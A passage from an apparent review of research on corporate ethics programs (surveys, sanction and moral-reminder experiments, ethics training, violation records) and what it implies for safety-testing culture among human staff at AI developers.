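He later compared nine parts of ethics programs, using answers from 5,065 employees of US companies. Unethical behavior was less frequent in organizations with a program, and it was less frequent the more parts the program had. Accountability policies, which hold staff responsible for their conduct, were most strongly linked to less misconduct. A code, training and communication, monitoring and auditing, and policies on investigating and correcting misconduct also had direct links. An ethics office,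 a reporting line and incentive policies had only indirect links, and screening job applicants had none.

Kaptein used these results to recommend that companies adopt a code first, then training and communication, then accountability policies, with a reporting line seventh. But the survey covered employees at one point in time, so it provides little evidence about what would have happened if their companies had adopted the parts in a different order. An AI developer depends heavily on its reporting channel, so it would have a particular reason to set one up earlier.

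Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Treviño (2010) reached a similar view of codes in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, a meta-analysis of more than thirty years of research on unethical choices at work. Having a code had no detectable effect once they accounted for other features of the organization, but an enforced code was associated with fewer unethical choices. Combining studies reduces random error but does not remove biases the studies share, and many of them relied on self-reports.

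These results qualify the case for values, since compliance-oriented programs rely most on accountability, monitoring and investigation. They do not contradict Weaver and Treviño, because that study measured what employees thought the program was for, while Kaptein counted which parts it had. A company can hold people accountable and still convince them that it acts on its values. The surveys give much less support to a program that replaces enforcement with values.

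### Same-source bias

Nearly all of this research is open to same-source bias. Suppose a company's values and its employees' conduct have no effect on each other, but employees' general liking for the company accounts for a quarter of the variation in both their ratings of its values and their descriptions of conduct. The two sets of answers will still have a correlation of 0.25, which is larger than the correlation Kaptein found for having a code. To produce his strongest correlation, 0.52, liking would have to account for about half of the variation in both. That seems unlikely, so this kind of bias probably does not explain the whole link.

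The survey of six companies gives another reason for caution. Killingsworth finds it striking that each of nine cultural features improved all seven outcomes. Real influences on behavior are rarely so uniform. Fair treatment, for example, would probably affect some outcomes much more than others. If employees' general opinion of their company influenced all their answers, it would produce this pattern.

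The bias is also likely to favor values over enforcement. Whether employees think their values match the company's is largely a matter of feeling, so their general attitude can easily affect the answer. It has less effect on their reports of how closely a supervisor watches them, which is more a question of fact. Value congruence could therefore look like the stronger influence even if both had the same effect on conduct.

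Some survey questions overlap with the outcome they are meant to explain. Kaptein asked whether managers would ever authorize unethical conduct to meet business goals, and also whether respondents had seen employees or managers behave unethically. Anyone who had watched a manager approve a misleading promise to a customer would answer both questions unfavorably. Part of the strong link between ratings of managers and reported misconduct therefore comes from the overlap between the questions.

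To avoid relying only on employees' own answers, Tyler and Blader also collected supervisors' ratings and ran the same analyses on them. This is an improvement because someone else describes the conduct. They concluded from both surveys that legitimacy and value congruence had more influence than command and control. But the ratings covered only some of the employees, and a supervisor sees only part of what an employee does. A rating of deference in particular has to rest on a general impression. Supervisors may also think well of people who respect them. In that case, a good relationship would raise both the employee's belief in the supervisor's authority and the supervisor's rating of the employee, even if the employee's conduct out of the supervisor's sight were no better than anyone else's.

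### Cause and effect

Even accurate answers would not show whether employees' attitudes and company programs affect misconduct or the reverse. An engineer who has begun to skip tests may excuse herself by saying that the rules are pointless and that she does not share the company's values. Kaptein concedes that seeing misconduct may lead employees to doubt their managers, rather than the other way around. Companies often monitor more strictly after a scandal, so strict programs and misconduct appear together even if the monitoring helps. Supervisors also tend to watch people they already suspect, which would make close supervision look less effective than it is.

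Top management's commitment to ethics could also produce both a values orientation and good conduct. In *Corporate ethics programs as control systems*, Weaver, Treviño and Cochran linked this commitment to a program's orientation. Managers who have it probably also set reasonable targets, choose honest subordinates and refuse dubious business. Employees would then report a values orientation and little misconduct, even if the program contributed nothing. In that case, a company that copied the program but lacked such managers would not get the same results.

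Surveying the same employees repeatedly over several years would help establish what came first, as would measuring conduct before and after a training course. Official records of violations would remove the reliance on employees' perceptions, though they are incomplete.

### Perceptions and actual programs

These surveys mostly measure how employees perceive a program, which a company can influence only through its codes, training, audits and managers. The employees Weaver and Treviño surveyed all worked for the same company. If its written program was the same for all of them, the differences in how they saw it must have come from something else, such as their department, their manager or their own outlook. In that case, the results are better evidence of what happens when staff trust a program than of which program to write.

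Kaptein's questions about codes have a similar limit. He recorded whether employees knew of a code, not whether one existed, and counted "unsure" as having none. He points out that a code nobody has heard of would count as no code, so the 2 percent is probably the most that the existence of a code alone could explain.

Surveys also work best for common misconduct. On Kaptein's scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), the average answer was 1.4. He began with 20 kinds of misconduct and dropped five because the answers varied too little to be useful. Since most answers were near "never", those five were probably the rarest. Dropping them made statistical sense, but it removed the rare, serious acts that matter most at an AI developer. Only 3 percent of Kaptein's respondents worked in research and development, and Tyler and Blader's first sample consisted mostly of staff who provided banking services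 to prominent customers.

The surveys provide the least evidence about leaders. Tyler sets aside the case in which leaders create an unethical climate so that they can break rules for personal profit. He thinks his arguments may apply to leaders too, and cites research on nursing home executives that found that deterrence had no significant effect on their compliance. But legitimacy can become a danger when the leaders are at fault. If a chief executive decides to release a model before the safety team has finished the tests that the framework requires, engineers who strongly believe that their leaders are entitled to be obeyed may be the least likely to object. Value congruence would help only if the engineers and the company share a commitment to testing, rather than, for instance, to releasing models before rivals do.

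### Surveys by compliance vendors

In 2023 LRN, a company that sells ethics training and advice, surveyed nearly 1,860 ethics and compliance professionals at organizations with at least 1,000 employees, in 26 industries and 10 countries. Nicodemus reported in Compliance Week, a trade publication, that 84 percent of respondents said their organizations relied on values rather than rules to get employees to follow the code of conduct. LRN also described values-based programs as more resilient in adversity than programs that simply enforce rules.

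The 84 percent figure is weak evidence that so many companies have values-oriented programs, and even weaker evidence that such programs work. Many respondents presumably help run the programs they described, and few people would say that their own company merely enforces rules. LRN asked about values "rather than" rules, although employees can see a program as strong on both. LRN would have learned more by asking staff at the same organizations what they thought their program was for.

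LRN's categories also favor one answer before any data is collected. According to the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), LRN classifies organizations that govern by command and control as "Blind Obedience", where employees act under threat of punishment. A company with strict access controls, fair discipline and good relations among its staff does not fit that description, though many nuclear plants or banks might aim to be that kind of company.

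Other vendors have compared programs with conduct or attitudes, and their findings conflict. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG reported in 2009 that companies with comprehensive programs, meaning all nine parts on its list, scored more than twice as high as other companies on several measures, including employees' belief that the company would protect a whistleblower. They also had less observed misconduct. Killingsworth calls this powerful evidence that programs change attitudes. But the other companies had anywhere from zero to eight parts, so the result doesn't show which parts matter or whether companies with eight do much worse than companies with nine. Companies that can afford all nine may also differ in other ways.

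The Corporate Executive Board, which sold research to executives, reached almost the opposite conclusion in 2007. It narrowed 45 possible predictors of misconduct to five, the strongest being fear of retaliation and discomfort with speaking up. Differences in companies' compliance controls did not seem to meaningfully affect how much misconduct employees saw. Killingsworth cites a Deloitte presentation in which fear of retaliation was almost twice as important as all the other factors combined. Because the study was proprietary, outsiders cannot easily find out why its results differ from KPMG's.

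Some of the academic research also has commercial ties. Kaptein was a director of KPMG Integrity while he was a professor, and Arthur Andersen's name is on the survey of six companies. These ties are no reason to dismiss the results. Kaptein's conclusion that a code alone explains about 2 percent of misconduct would not help a consultant sell codes. But a consultant has more to gain from finding that a fuller program works better, as Kaptein's later survey did.

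Researchers could settle some of these disagreements by giving different training to randomly chosen groups of staff. Guillem Casoliva Cabana, who wrote his doctoral thesis on ethical culture in teams, made this point in 2024 on *Culture & Compliance Chronicles*, a podcast from the American law firm Ropes & Gray. He was surprised at how little anyone knows about whether ethics programs work, given that companies run randomized A/B tests on so much else. He thought that testing compliance training the same way should not be so difficult.

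## Experiments on sanctions, codes and training

In an experiment, researchers assign people, ideally at random, to face a penalty, hear a moral appeal or take a course. If the groups then behave differently, the researchers can attribute the difference to what they changed, which they cannot do with a one-time survey of employees. Experiments are usually less realistic, however, because most of those on sanctions use small sums of money and participants who have never worked together.

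### Weak sanctions

Many of these experiments use a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. Deciding whether to follow a safety rule at work is often a social dilemma. An engineer who skips a test saves herself a week, while the whole company and the public bear the risk.

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, ran three studies using a scenario about companies that had agreed to limit their pollution. In the first two, people cooperated less under a weak sanctioning system than under none at all. The second study suggested that this happened because people tended to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one when there was a sanction, and in a business decision the gain from not cooperating easily outweighs a weak penalty.

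In *It's Just Business*, Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2022) tested whether people misrepresent facts to a different extent when they approach a decision as business rather than as ethics, and found that they do. People taking the two approaches differed in how they weighed costs and benefits, how much they cared about others and how abstractly they thought. Changing these ways of thinking raised or lowered misrepresentation. Staff at an AI developer who treat an outside evaluation as a negotiation may therefore find it easier to leave out an awkward result.

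Killingsworth cites the best-known experiment on weak penalties, a field study of day-care fines. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay when parents came late. After four weeks of counting late pickups, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centers. Parents who came at least ten minutes late paid 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time, while a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centers dropped the fine at the start of week 17 without explanation.

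These are the average numbers of late pickups per center per week, calculated from the published figures:

| Period | Six centers with the fine | Four centers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 5–16, whole period of the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness stayed high after the fine ended. The usual explanation is crowding out, but Gneezy and Rustichini also offer one based on information. The parents' contract gave the closing time but no consequence for missing it, so parents could imagine something serious, such as losing their place, if they came late too often. Once the center announced a fine, they had reason to think nothing worse would happen. That would explain why lateness rose gradually over several weeks, as parents tested how late they could be,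 and why it did not fall when the fine ended.

These explanations have different implications for an AI developer. If the parents had learned how mild the punishment was, they were responding to the expected penalty, much as Becker's model predicts. Announcing a trivial penalty for skipping a safety test would then do harm, because staff who had feared dismissal would learn that they risked only a note in their file. The developer could avoid this by announcing a serious penalty or by leaving the consequences open. If the fine instead weakened the parents' sense of duty, a heavier penalty would have to offset that loss before it improved compliance.

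The paper does not claim that every fine has this effect, and it predicts that a very large one would stop parents from coming late. Parents also knew that a teacher would notice if they were late, whereas someone who misleads an evaluator can hope to escape detection. In later survey experiments, by contrast, online respondents who imagined themselves in the parents' position said they would come late less often under a fine, and they returned to their earlier answers once it ended. People may predict their own conduct poorly, so this does not refute the field result, but that result comes from ten centers in one part of one city.

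### Sanctions and trust

In three experiments reported in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, Mulder and colleagues (2006) imposed a sanction on some groups and then removed it. Members of these groups trusted one another less than members of groups that had never had the sanction. Where trust had been high at first, the sanction also reduced cooperation.

The likely reason is that sanctions obscure why people behave well. If an engineer's colleagues run every test when auditors check, she cannot tell whether they care about the tests or fear the auditors. If the checks stop, she may expect her colleagues to cut corners, and she may then see little point in being the only one who still runs every test.

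Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) found a similar pattern in two laboratory experiments. Cooperation fell significantly after they removed a system of rewards and punishments, and trust in others' cooperation helped explain why. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, found that people who already had a sanctioning system supported it strongly and were more pessimistic about what the group could achieve without it. They concluded that introducing sanctions may be irreversible, because the system creates the need for itself.

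This research gives a company without audits a reason to think before introducing them. People sometimes use it to argue that companies should monitor less, but it suggests that a developer that already has audits should keep them, since conduct may get worse after they end than if they had never existed.

People may also respond to a sanction by misbehaving in some other way. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006), in *When sanctions fail to increase cooperation in social dilemmas*, gave participants an alternative way to act selfishly and found that a sanction could then leave the group worse off, especially when people did not expect others to cooperate. Mulder, van Dijk and De Cremer (2006), in *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations*, add that sanctions may lead people to selfish options they had not considered before, and that the damage depends partly on how much they trust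 the authority that punishes them. If an AI developer penalizes late test reports, for example, a team might meet the deadline by running a weaker test, and the company would know less about its model.

In *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (2025) ran eight laboratory experiments on how penalties affect work that no contract can fully specify. One participant played an employer and another a worker. The employer offered a wage and requested an effort level between 1 and 20. Each unit of effort earned the employer 35 points and cost the worker 7, except that the first unit was free. A purely selfish worker would take any acceptable wage and choose an effort of 1, while the pair together would earn most at an effort of 20.

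In some versions the employer could add a fine of up to 80 points for falling short of the requested effort. An effort of 12 cost the worker 77 points, so a selfish worker would rather supply it than pay the fine. An effort of 13 cost 84 points, so the same worker would choose an effort of 1 and pay the fine. The employer could therefore enforce an effort of at most 12, and anything higher depended on the worker's goodwill.

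Workers were willing to supply extra effort under contracts based on trust, but under contracts with enforceable penalties or bonuses they supplied none beyond the enforced level. This loss of voluntary effort continued after the incentives ended, and it was greatest among pairs who worked together repeatedly. It occurred mostly because employers offered lower wages when they could use incentives. Workers were no less willing to repay a generous wage.

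At an AI developer, effort above 12 would correspond to looking for dangerous behavior that the required tests do not cover. The wage result suggests that the damage may come less from the checks than from what managers withdraw when they introduce them. A company that adds audits and also cuts the time teams have for open-ended testing might lose more than one that only adds audits.

### When sanctions worked

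Experiments on social dilemmas show that sanctions usually increase cooperation. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 results from 76 papers. Punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who faced punishment cooperated more than about three-quarters of the people who did not. Rewards raised cooperation by 0.51 standard deviations, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

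Punishment worked better when people had to pay to impose it. Balliet and colleagues had predicted this because such people appear to care about the group rather than themselves. For a company, the equivalent would be penalties that hurt the business, such as delaying a launch or dismissing a star researcher who broke the safety rules. Punishment also worked better in groups that stayed together than among people who met once or changed partners. Contrary to Balliet and colleagues' prediction, it made no difference whether the punishment came from an authority or from other members of the group.

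These results are consistent with the experiments on removing sanctions, because the average mostly describes behavior while incentives were in place. But they make it unlikely that the typical sanction backfires.

A fine for late pickups later worked in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that ran 32 after-school centers and began fining late parents in January 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) found that late pickups fell from an average of about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, a drop of nearly 40 percent.

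They point to three differences from Haifa. The town planned the fine with a working group that included parents. It justified the fine by the burden on staff, not by the money, which came to only about 9,000 euros a year. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, with exclusion of the child as a last resort, so parents could not conclude, as those in Haifa might have, that a small payment was the worst they faced.

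All the centers got the fine at once, so there was no comparison group, and nobody can tell which of the three features mattered. Lateness was also rare before the fine, at about 0.6 percent of pickups. Still, the case fits the idea that a penalty does less harm when the people who face it helped design it and know whom it protects. An AI developer could apply this by having the engineers who run safety tests help decide the penalty for skipping one.

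### Moral appeals and reminders

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a moral appeal to cooperate worked as well as sanctions, and the cooperation it produced was more likely to last. This is among the more direct laboratory evidence for a values-based approach, though it comes from only two experiments.

Better-known research on moral reminders has held up poorly. In *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) paid students to solve number puzzles and let some of them report their own scores without anyone checking. Beforehand, some tried to recall the Ten Commandments and others recalled ten books they had read in high school. Participants who had no chance to cheat solved an average of 3.1 puzzles. Those who could cheat reported 4.2 after recalling books, but 2.8 after recalling the commandments. A reminder lasting a few minutes appeared to eliminate cheating.

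Verschuere and colleagues (2018) coordinated a replication in 25 laboratories, with 5,786 participants, to test whether a moral reminder reduces cheating. All the laboratories followed the same preregistered plan. In the main analysis, which covered 19 of them, participants who could cheat reported solving 0.11 more puzzles after the moral reminder than after a neutral one. The difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and it was in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

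A second popular idea was that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top instead of at the bottom. Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman (2012) supported it with laboratory experiments and with data from a car insurance company, whose customers appeared to report about 10 percent more miles driven when they signed first. In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the laboratory effect. The following year, the researchers who write the blog Data Colada presented evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. For example, the reported mileages were spread almost evenly between 0 and 50,000, which would not happen with real drivers. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted the 2012 article.

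An AI developer therefore has no good evidence that a pledge at the top of a safety report makes the report more honest. It may still want a signature to identify who is responsible if the report turns out to be false. The failed tests used brief prompts, so they don't show whether years of consistent conduct by managers can strengthen employees' values. But compliance training often relies on such prompts, and the retracted study once looked like strong field evidence that they worked.

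### Stakes, time and participants

Laboratory stakes are small, which probably makes moral motives look stronger than they would be when more is at stake. A student may give up a few dollars to be honest, but a manager who delays the release of a model may lose a bonus, and the company may lose its lead. A moral appeal that works in a laboratory might have much less effect under that pressure. Small stakes also limit the severity of penalties, so the experiments in which sanctions backfire are better evidence about warnings and token deductions than about dismissal.

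A laboratory session can capture a person's first reaction to a rule, but habits and reputations take longer to form. In Haifa, lateness rose for several weeks before it settled, so an experiment of a few days would have underestimated the effect. Longer relationships do not always have the same effect. Punishment was more effective in groups that stayed together in the experiments that Balliet and colleagues reviewed, but Gächter and colleagues found the most lasting damage among pairs who kept working together. A company has both kinds of relationship, since staff judge one another as colleagues and also receive pay and instructions from managers.

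Student participants differ from engineers in age and experience, but a more important difference may be that they rarely share a history or a mission. Mulder and colleagues found that sanctions reduced cooperation where trust was initially high. A small AI developer whose staff joined because they believe in its purpose might resemble those high-trust groups more than a large bank does, so a clumsy penalty might harm it more. This extrapolation is plausible, but nobody has tested it at such a company.

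Many experiments also leave out witnesses. *The Effects of Investigative Sanctioning Systems on Wrongdoing, Reporting, and Helping* criticizes earlier research for mostly considering one party, although wrongdoing often involves a victim and observers too. An experiment in which participants choose privately cannot show whether a sanction would make a colleague more likely to report a skipped test.

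These experiments can show that an effect is possible and help explain why it occurs, but they give little idea of how large it would be in a company. Experiments with working professionals partly address this limitation.

### Experiments with professionals

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether a code of ethics changes the decisions software developers make. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, publishes a code that asks members to avoid harm, be honest and respect privacy, among other duties. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, the researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work, and explicitly told some participants to consider the code. These participants gave much the same answers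 as the others.

The participants read the code once, in a survey, and it came from an outside body that could not reward or punish them at work. A company, however, can enforce its own code. Even so, the result matches Kaptein's finding that a code explains little by itself, and it gives an AI developer reason to doubt that circulating its safety framework will change how engineers decide.

In *Incentives and culture in risk compliance*, Sheedy, Zhang and Tam (2019) had finance professionals make decisions under risk rules and varied both their pay scheme and the risk climate, or shared attitude toward managing risk. Participants complied less when their pay depended on profit than when it was fixed, and more when the climate favored following the rules. The results support changing both pay and culture. At an AI developer, this would mean that a bonus for launching on time could undo some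 of the benefit of a strong safety culture.

*An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* (Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues, 2013) made a broader comparison between command-and-control, in which the government sets rules and punishes violations, and self-regulation, in which companies rely on ethical norms and internal compliance systems. These categories differ somewhat from compliance-oriented and values-oriented programs, because a company's own audits and dismissals count as self-regulation.

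The researchers gave 161 people, most of them routinely involved in environmental decisions at work, stories about a manager who breaks environmental law. In one, the manager ignores an order from the US Environmental Protection Agency. In the other, the company releases a toxic substance into a local waterway at levels 200 percent above its permit. Respondents said how likely they were to do the same. In 70.5 percent of the 237 usable answers, they said there was no chance, but 38 percent of respondents admitted some chance in at least one story.

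The researchers randomly varied the company's compliance system, the weight it gave to ethics and what it had done to earlier violators in the stories. Respondents then rated how likely and how severe various consequences would be for them. The table shows how each factor changed the odds that a respondent was willing to break the law, when the researchers analyzed all the factors together.

| Factor | Source of the information | Change in odds | Statistically significant |
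|---|---|---|---|
| Legal sanctions, per unit on a scale | Respondent's own rating | −43% | Yes |
| Informal sanctions, per unit on a scale | Respondent's own rating | −51% | Yes |
| Career benefit, per point out of ten | Respondent's own rating | +22% | Yes |
| Company fired an earlier violator | Varied at random | −39% | No |
| Company severely reprimanded one | Varied at random | −48% | No |
| Random audits | Varied at random | −29% | No |
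| Anonymous hotline | Varied at random | −11% | No |
| Mandatory ethics training | Varied at random | +13% | No |
| Ethics guides hiring and promotion | Varied at random | −32% | No |

Simpson and colleagues conclude that credible legal penalties and informal sanctions were the most effective, and that internal compliance systems had no significant effect. Their evidence for the first conclusion is weaker than it looks because the factors that mattered were the respondents' own ratings, which makes this part of the research a survey. People who would never pollute may also be quick to imagine severe consequences. The researchers did vary the company features at random, but these made no reliable difference.

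The second conclusion is also uncertain. Most company features had estimated effects in the expected direction, and some of the estimated reductions were large, but the sample was too small to distinguish them from chance. The experiment also compared audits, hotlines and training with a company that had only an ethics code. It included no company without a program, so it cannot show that compliance systems are useless.

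The scale for informal sanctions combined losing the respect of business associates, losing one's job and harming one's job prospects. Losing respect fits a values-oriented program, in which colleagues uphold shared standards, while dismissal is a standard enforcement tool. The result therefore supports strong consequences inside a company but does not show which kind of program should provide them.

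Informal sanctions deterred people less when they expected the offense to help their careers. Among people who saw no career benefit in the offense, the predicted probability of being willing to commit it fell from 31 percent when informal sanctions seemed weak to 6 percent when they seemed strong. Among people who rated the career benefit at five out of ten, it fell only from 47 to 30 percent. The interaction was modest, but Simpson and colleagues use it to suggest that companies reward managers for compliance as well as profit. An AI developer could do so by considering the quality of safety testing in promotion decisions.

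The participants were mostly men with long careers, and most of the people invited did not take part. Only three of the 48 companies the researchers approached agreed to send out the survey, and one of those withdrew. In a second round, only about 12 percent of the people invited responded. The survey also measured whether people said they would break the law, not whether they actually did.

### Ethics training

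Researchers have evaluated training far more often than other parts of ethics programs, largely because universities teach ethics courses and can test their students. In *Evidence Review of Business Ethics Interventions*, Gulseren and Turner (2019) reviewed the meta-analyses published since 1990 and found that training had minimal to moderate effects.

Medeiros and colleagues (2017) found in a meta-analysis of 83 studies that business ethics courses had large effects on ethical decision-making and moderate effects on ethical behavior, but minimal effects on moral reasoning, attitudes and awareness. These results fit poorly with the theory that training improves conduct by first changing people's values. But people can learn the answer a course expects in a decision exercise, so these gains may not carry over to work.

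Courses worked better when participants spent less time in lectures and more time practicing, and when they took part actively. Courses of four to nine hours did better than shorter or longer ones. An earlier meta-analysis found that training aimed at participants' development had larger effects than compliance training, which gives some support to a values-based approach. Online courses worked best for teaching codes of conduct, while face-to-face teaching worked best for ethical awareness and for discussing the consequences of decisions. An AI developer could teach its access rules online and discuss cases with ambiguous test results in small face-to-face groups.

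Evaluations showed larger effects when the person who taught the course also evaluated it. Voluntary courses appeared to work better than mandatory ones, but people who volunteer for ethics training may be readier to learn from it. A company that makes its training mandatory should therefore expect smaller effects than the published averages.

In *Is Formal Ethics Training Merely Cosmetic?*, Warren, Gaspar and Laufer (2014) surveyed employees of a bank before and after it introduced formal ethics training. Two years after a single session, employees reported less unethical behavior around them, stronger intentions to act ethically and more confidence in how the bank handled ethics. They also attached more importance to the bank's stated values at first, but this gain had faded after the second year.

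The improvements in conduct thus outlasted the change in values, which conflicts with the idea that training works by instilling an organization's values. Perhaps employees had learned what the bank expected of them and what their colleagues would now tolerate. However, the study compared the same bank at different times, so other changes there could explain the results, and it relied entirely on employees' own answers. Ruling out other causes would require a comparison with similar branches that had not yet received the training.

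Randomized trials of this kind inside organizations remain rare. One of the few is *Proud to Belong* by Harris, Borcan and colleagues (2022), who randomly assigned police officers in Ghana to training in ethics and integrity. The strongly values-oriented course appealed to the officers' original wish to serve the public and encouraged them to see themselves as "agents of change" within the police. Twenty months later, the trained officers expressed stricter views on unethical behavior at work and better attitudes toward citizens than the control group. They also cheated less in a game played for real money.

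This trial gives better evidence than most that a values-based course can have lasting effects, because the officers did not choose whether to take it and the researchers measured conduct as well as opinions. But the officers knew what the training had taught, which may have influenced their answers, and the game involved small sums. The trial compared training with no training, so it does not show whether spending the same money on supervising traffic stops would have reduced bribery more.

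## Records of violations

Records of workplace misconduct kept by regulators, courts and companies let researchers study real decisions with more at stake than the small sums in a laboratory game. An inspector or a judge decides whether a violation occurred, so employees' liking for their company cannot inflate the results as it can in a survey. But the records include only violations that someone detected and wrote down.

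### Violations committed and violations recorded

The number in the record is a product of three quantities:

recorded violations = violations committed × share detected × share of detected violations that someone writes down

Suppose staff at an AI developer skip 40 required safety tests in a year. Colleagues notice 4 of these cases and managers log half of those, so the log contains 2 violations. The next year, the company introduces audits and makes managers log every case. Staff skip only 20 tests, but auditors catch half, so the log contains 10 violations. Recorded violations have increased fivefold even though staff skipped half as many tests.

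Researchers seldom know the two shares. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) point out that the United States has no national database of corporate crime and no equivalent of the victim surveys that criminologists use to estimate unreported street crime. Such a survey would be hard to design because, unlike burglary victims, people who breathe polluted air or use a poorly tested product usually don't know about the violation.

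*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates that only about one-third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. The estimate is based on the difference in detection when former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came under extra scrutiny, following the firm's collapse after the Enron scandal. That scrutiny could expose frauds already under way but could not have caused them. On that estimate, a measure that doubled the detection rate would double recorded fraud even if nobody's conduct changed.

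Most parts of an ethics program affect both how people behave and how often violations are detected, so this problem affects all the research on them. A comparison is more convincing if everyone in it faces the same chance of detection, or if better detection would push the numbers in the opposite direction from the result.

### Formal programs and workplace safety

*Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002) tested the assumption behind the sentencing guidelines that ethics programs reduce lawbreaking. The study compared US companies' programs, including codes, communication and training, with the violations that inspectors had recorded under the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Companies with more developed programs did not have fewer violations, but companies with declining profits had more.

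This result is less favorable than Kaptein's survey finding that misconduct was rarer where programs had more parts. Detection may explain some of the difference. A program that encourages workers to complain about hazards can also bring in inspectors, and the violations they find would hide some of the program's benefit. Many corporate ethics programs also deal mainly with matters such as bribes, gifts and conflicts of interest. There is little reason to expect training on those subjects to lead a company to put guards on its machines, or a general ethics course to improve an AI developer's safety testing.

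Other studies also link violations to profits, though not reliably. *Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality*, a study of 80 US industrial companies, linked lower profitability in an industry to more detected serious violations of federal environmental law. It is also one of the few record-based studies that measured ethical climate, which was linked to violations only in combination with other features of the company or its industry. *Exploring the Relationship Between Profit-Squeeze and Occupational Safety and Health Violations*, which covers 77 companies from 1993 to 2000, found mixed evidence that squeezed profits lead to safety violations. Pressure at an AI developer may come less from falling profits than from a rival's release date, and none of these studies measured that kind of pressure.

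### When companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies that promise to police themselves actually do so. They studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these facilities had formally committed to regulating themselves, which in the US typically means looking for their own violations, disclosing them to the Environmental Protection Agency and correcting them.

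Facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance history were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on a company's own sense of obligation but cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

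The result on surveillance is fairly persuasive because closer inspection should uncover more violations, making the closely watched facilities look worse. The result on threats is less certain because regulators probably threaten the facilities they trust least, which might have broken their promises anyway. Still, together the findings fit the idea that monitoring and threats have different effects, so that a regulator can inspect often without presenting every commitment as a way to escape punishment.

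Facilities made these commitments to a regulator, not employees to an employer. The closest counterpart in AI is a developer's published safety framework, which is also a company's promise about its own conduct. If the comparison holds, such a promise is more reliable where outsiders regularly inspect the work and less reliable where a company with a bad record makes it under pressure. The findings also give a company some reason to audit teams that have sincerely committed to a safety rule, not only those that resist it.

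### Advertised values and perceived integrity

Companies also make promises by advertising their values, and these promises are easy to make. In *The value of corporate culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) compared advertised values with the integrity that employees saw in their managers.

Guiso and colleagues first collected the values that S&P 500 companies listed on their websites in 2011, as a 2013 working paper describes in detail. Of these companies, 85 percent had a section on corporate culture. About 70 percent advertised integrity or a closely related value such as honesty or accountability, and 80 percent advertised innovation or a similar value. Companies that advertised integrity were no more profitable than others and faced class-action lawsuits just as often. Their customers were more satisfied, perhaps because companies write these pages with customers in mind.

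*The Value of Corporate Values*, an early draft by Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2011), reported no correlation between the values companies advertised and the values their employees, or even managers, shared. An AI developer's web page about safety is therefore very poor evidence of its safety culture.

For the second part, the researchers used surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. The sample covered 679 companies and about 410,000 full-time employees between 2007 and 2011. Employees rated the statements that management's actions matched its words and that management was honest and ethical in its business practices. Companies whose integrity score was one standard deviation higher had a Tobin's q (market value divided by the value of assets) 0.19 standard deviations higher and profitability 0.09 standard deviations higher.

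Employees' general liking for a successful company could produce a link between integrity and performance, a problem Guiso and colleagues call a halo effect. In their model, an employee's answer about integrity, x, is the sum of a true opinion, x\*, and a halo, h. The answer to another question, z, is likewise z\* + h. If z\* is unrelated to integrity, controlling for z removes much of the halo. Guiso and colleagues controlled for answers to "This is a physically safe place to work" and, as an alternative, "I can be myself around here", and the link remained.

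The correction depends on z\* being unrelated to integrity, which is doubtful for the question about safety. A manager who hides hazards is both dishonest and dangerous, so employees' true opinions about integrity and safety are probably correlated. The companies had also applied for a ranking of good employers, which companies with unhappy staff would tend to avoid.

A larger limitation is that this second part measured business success, such as productivity, profits and appeal to job applicants, rather than misconduct. Perceived integrity might also be associated with fewer violations, but the study's evidence on lawsuits concerns only the advertised values.

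Publicly traded companies scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private companies, although those once backed by venture capital showed no such drop. Guiso and colleagues suggest that shareholders undervalue integrity because its costs come before its benefits. A publicly traded AI developer could face the same pressure, since investors would see a delayed release immediately but might never learn that the delay had prevented an accident.

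### Ethics content in a licensing exam

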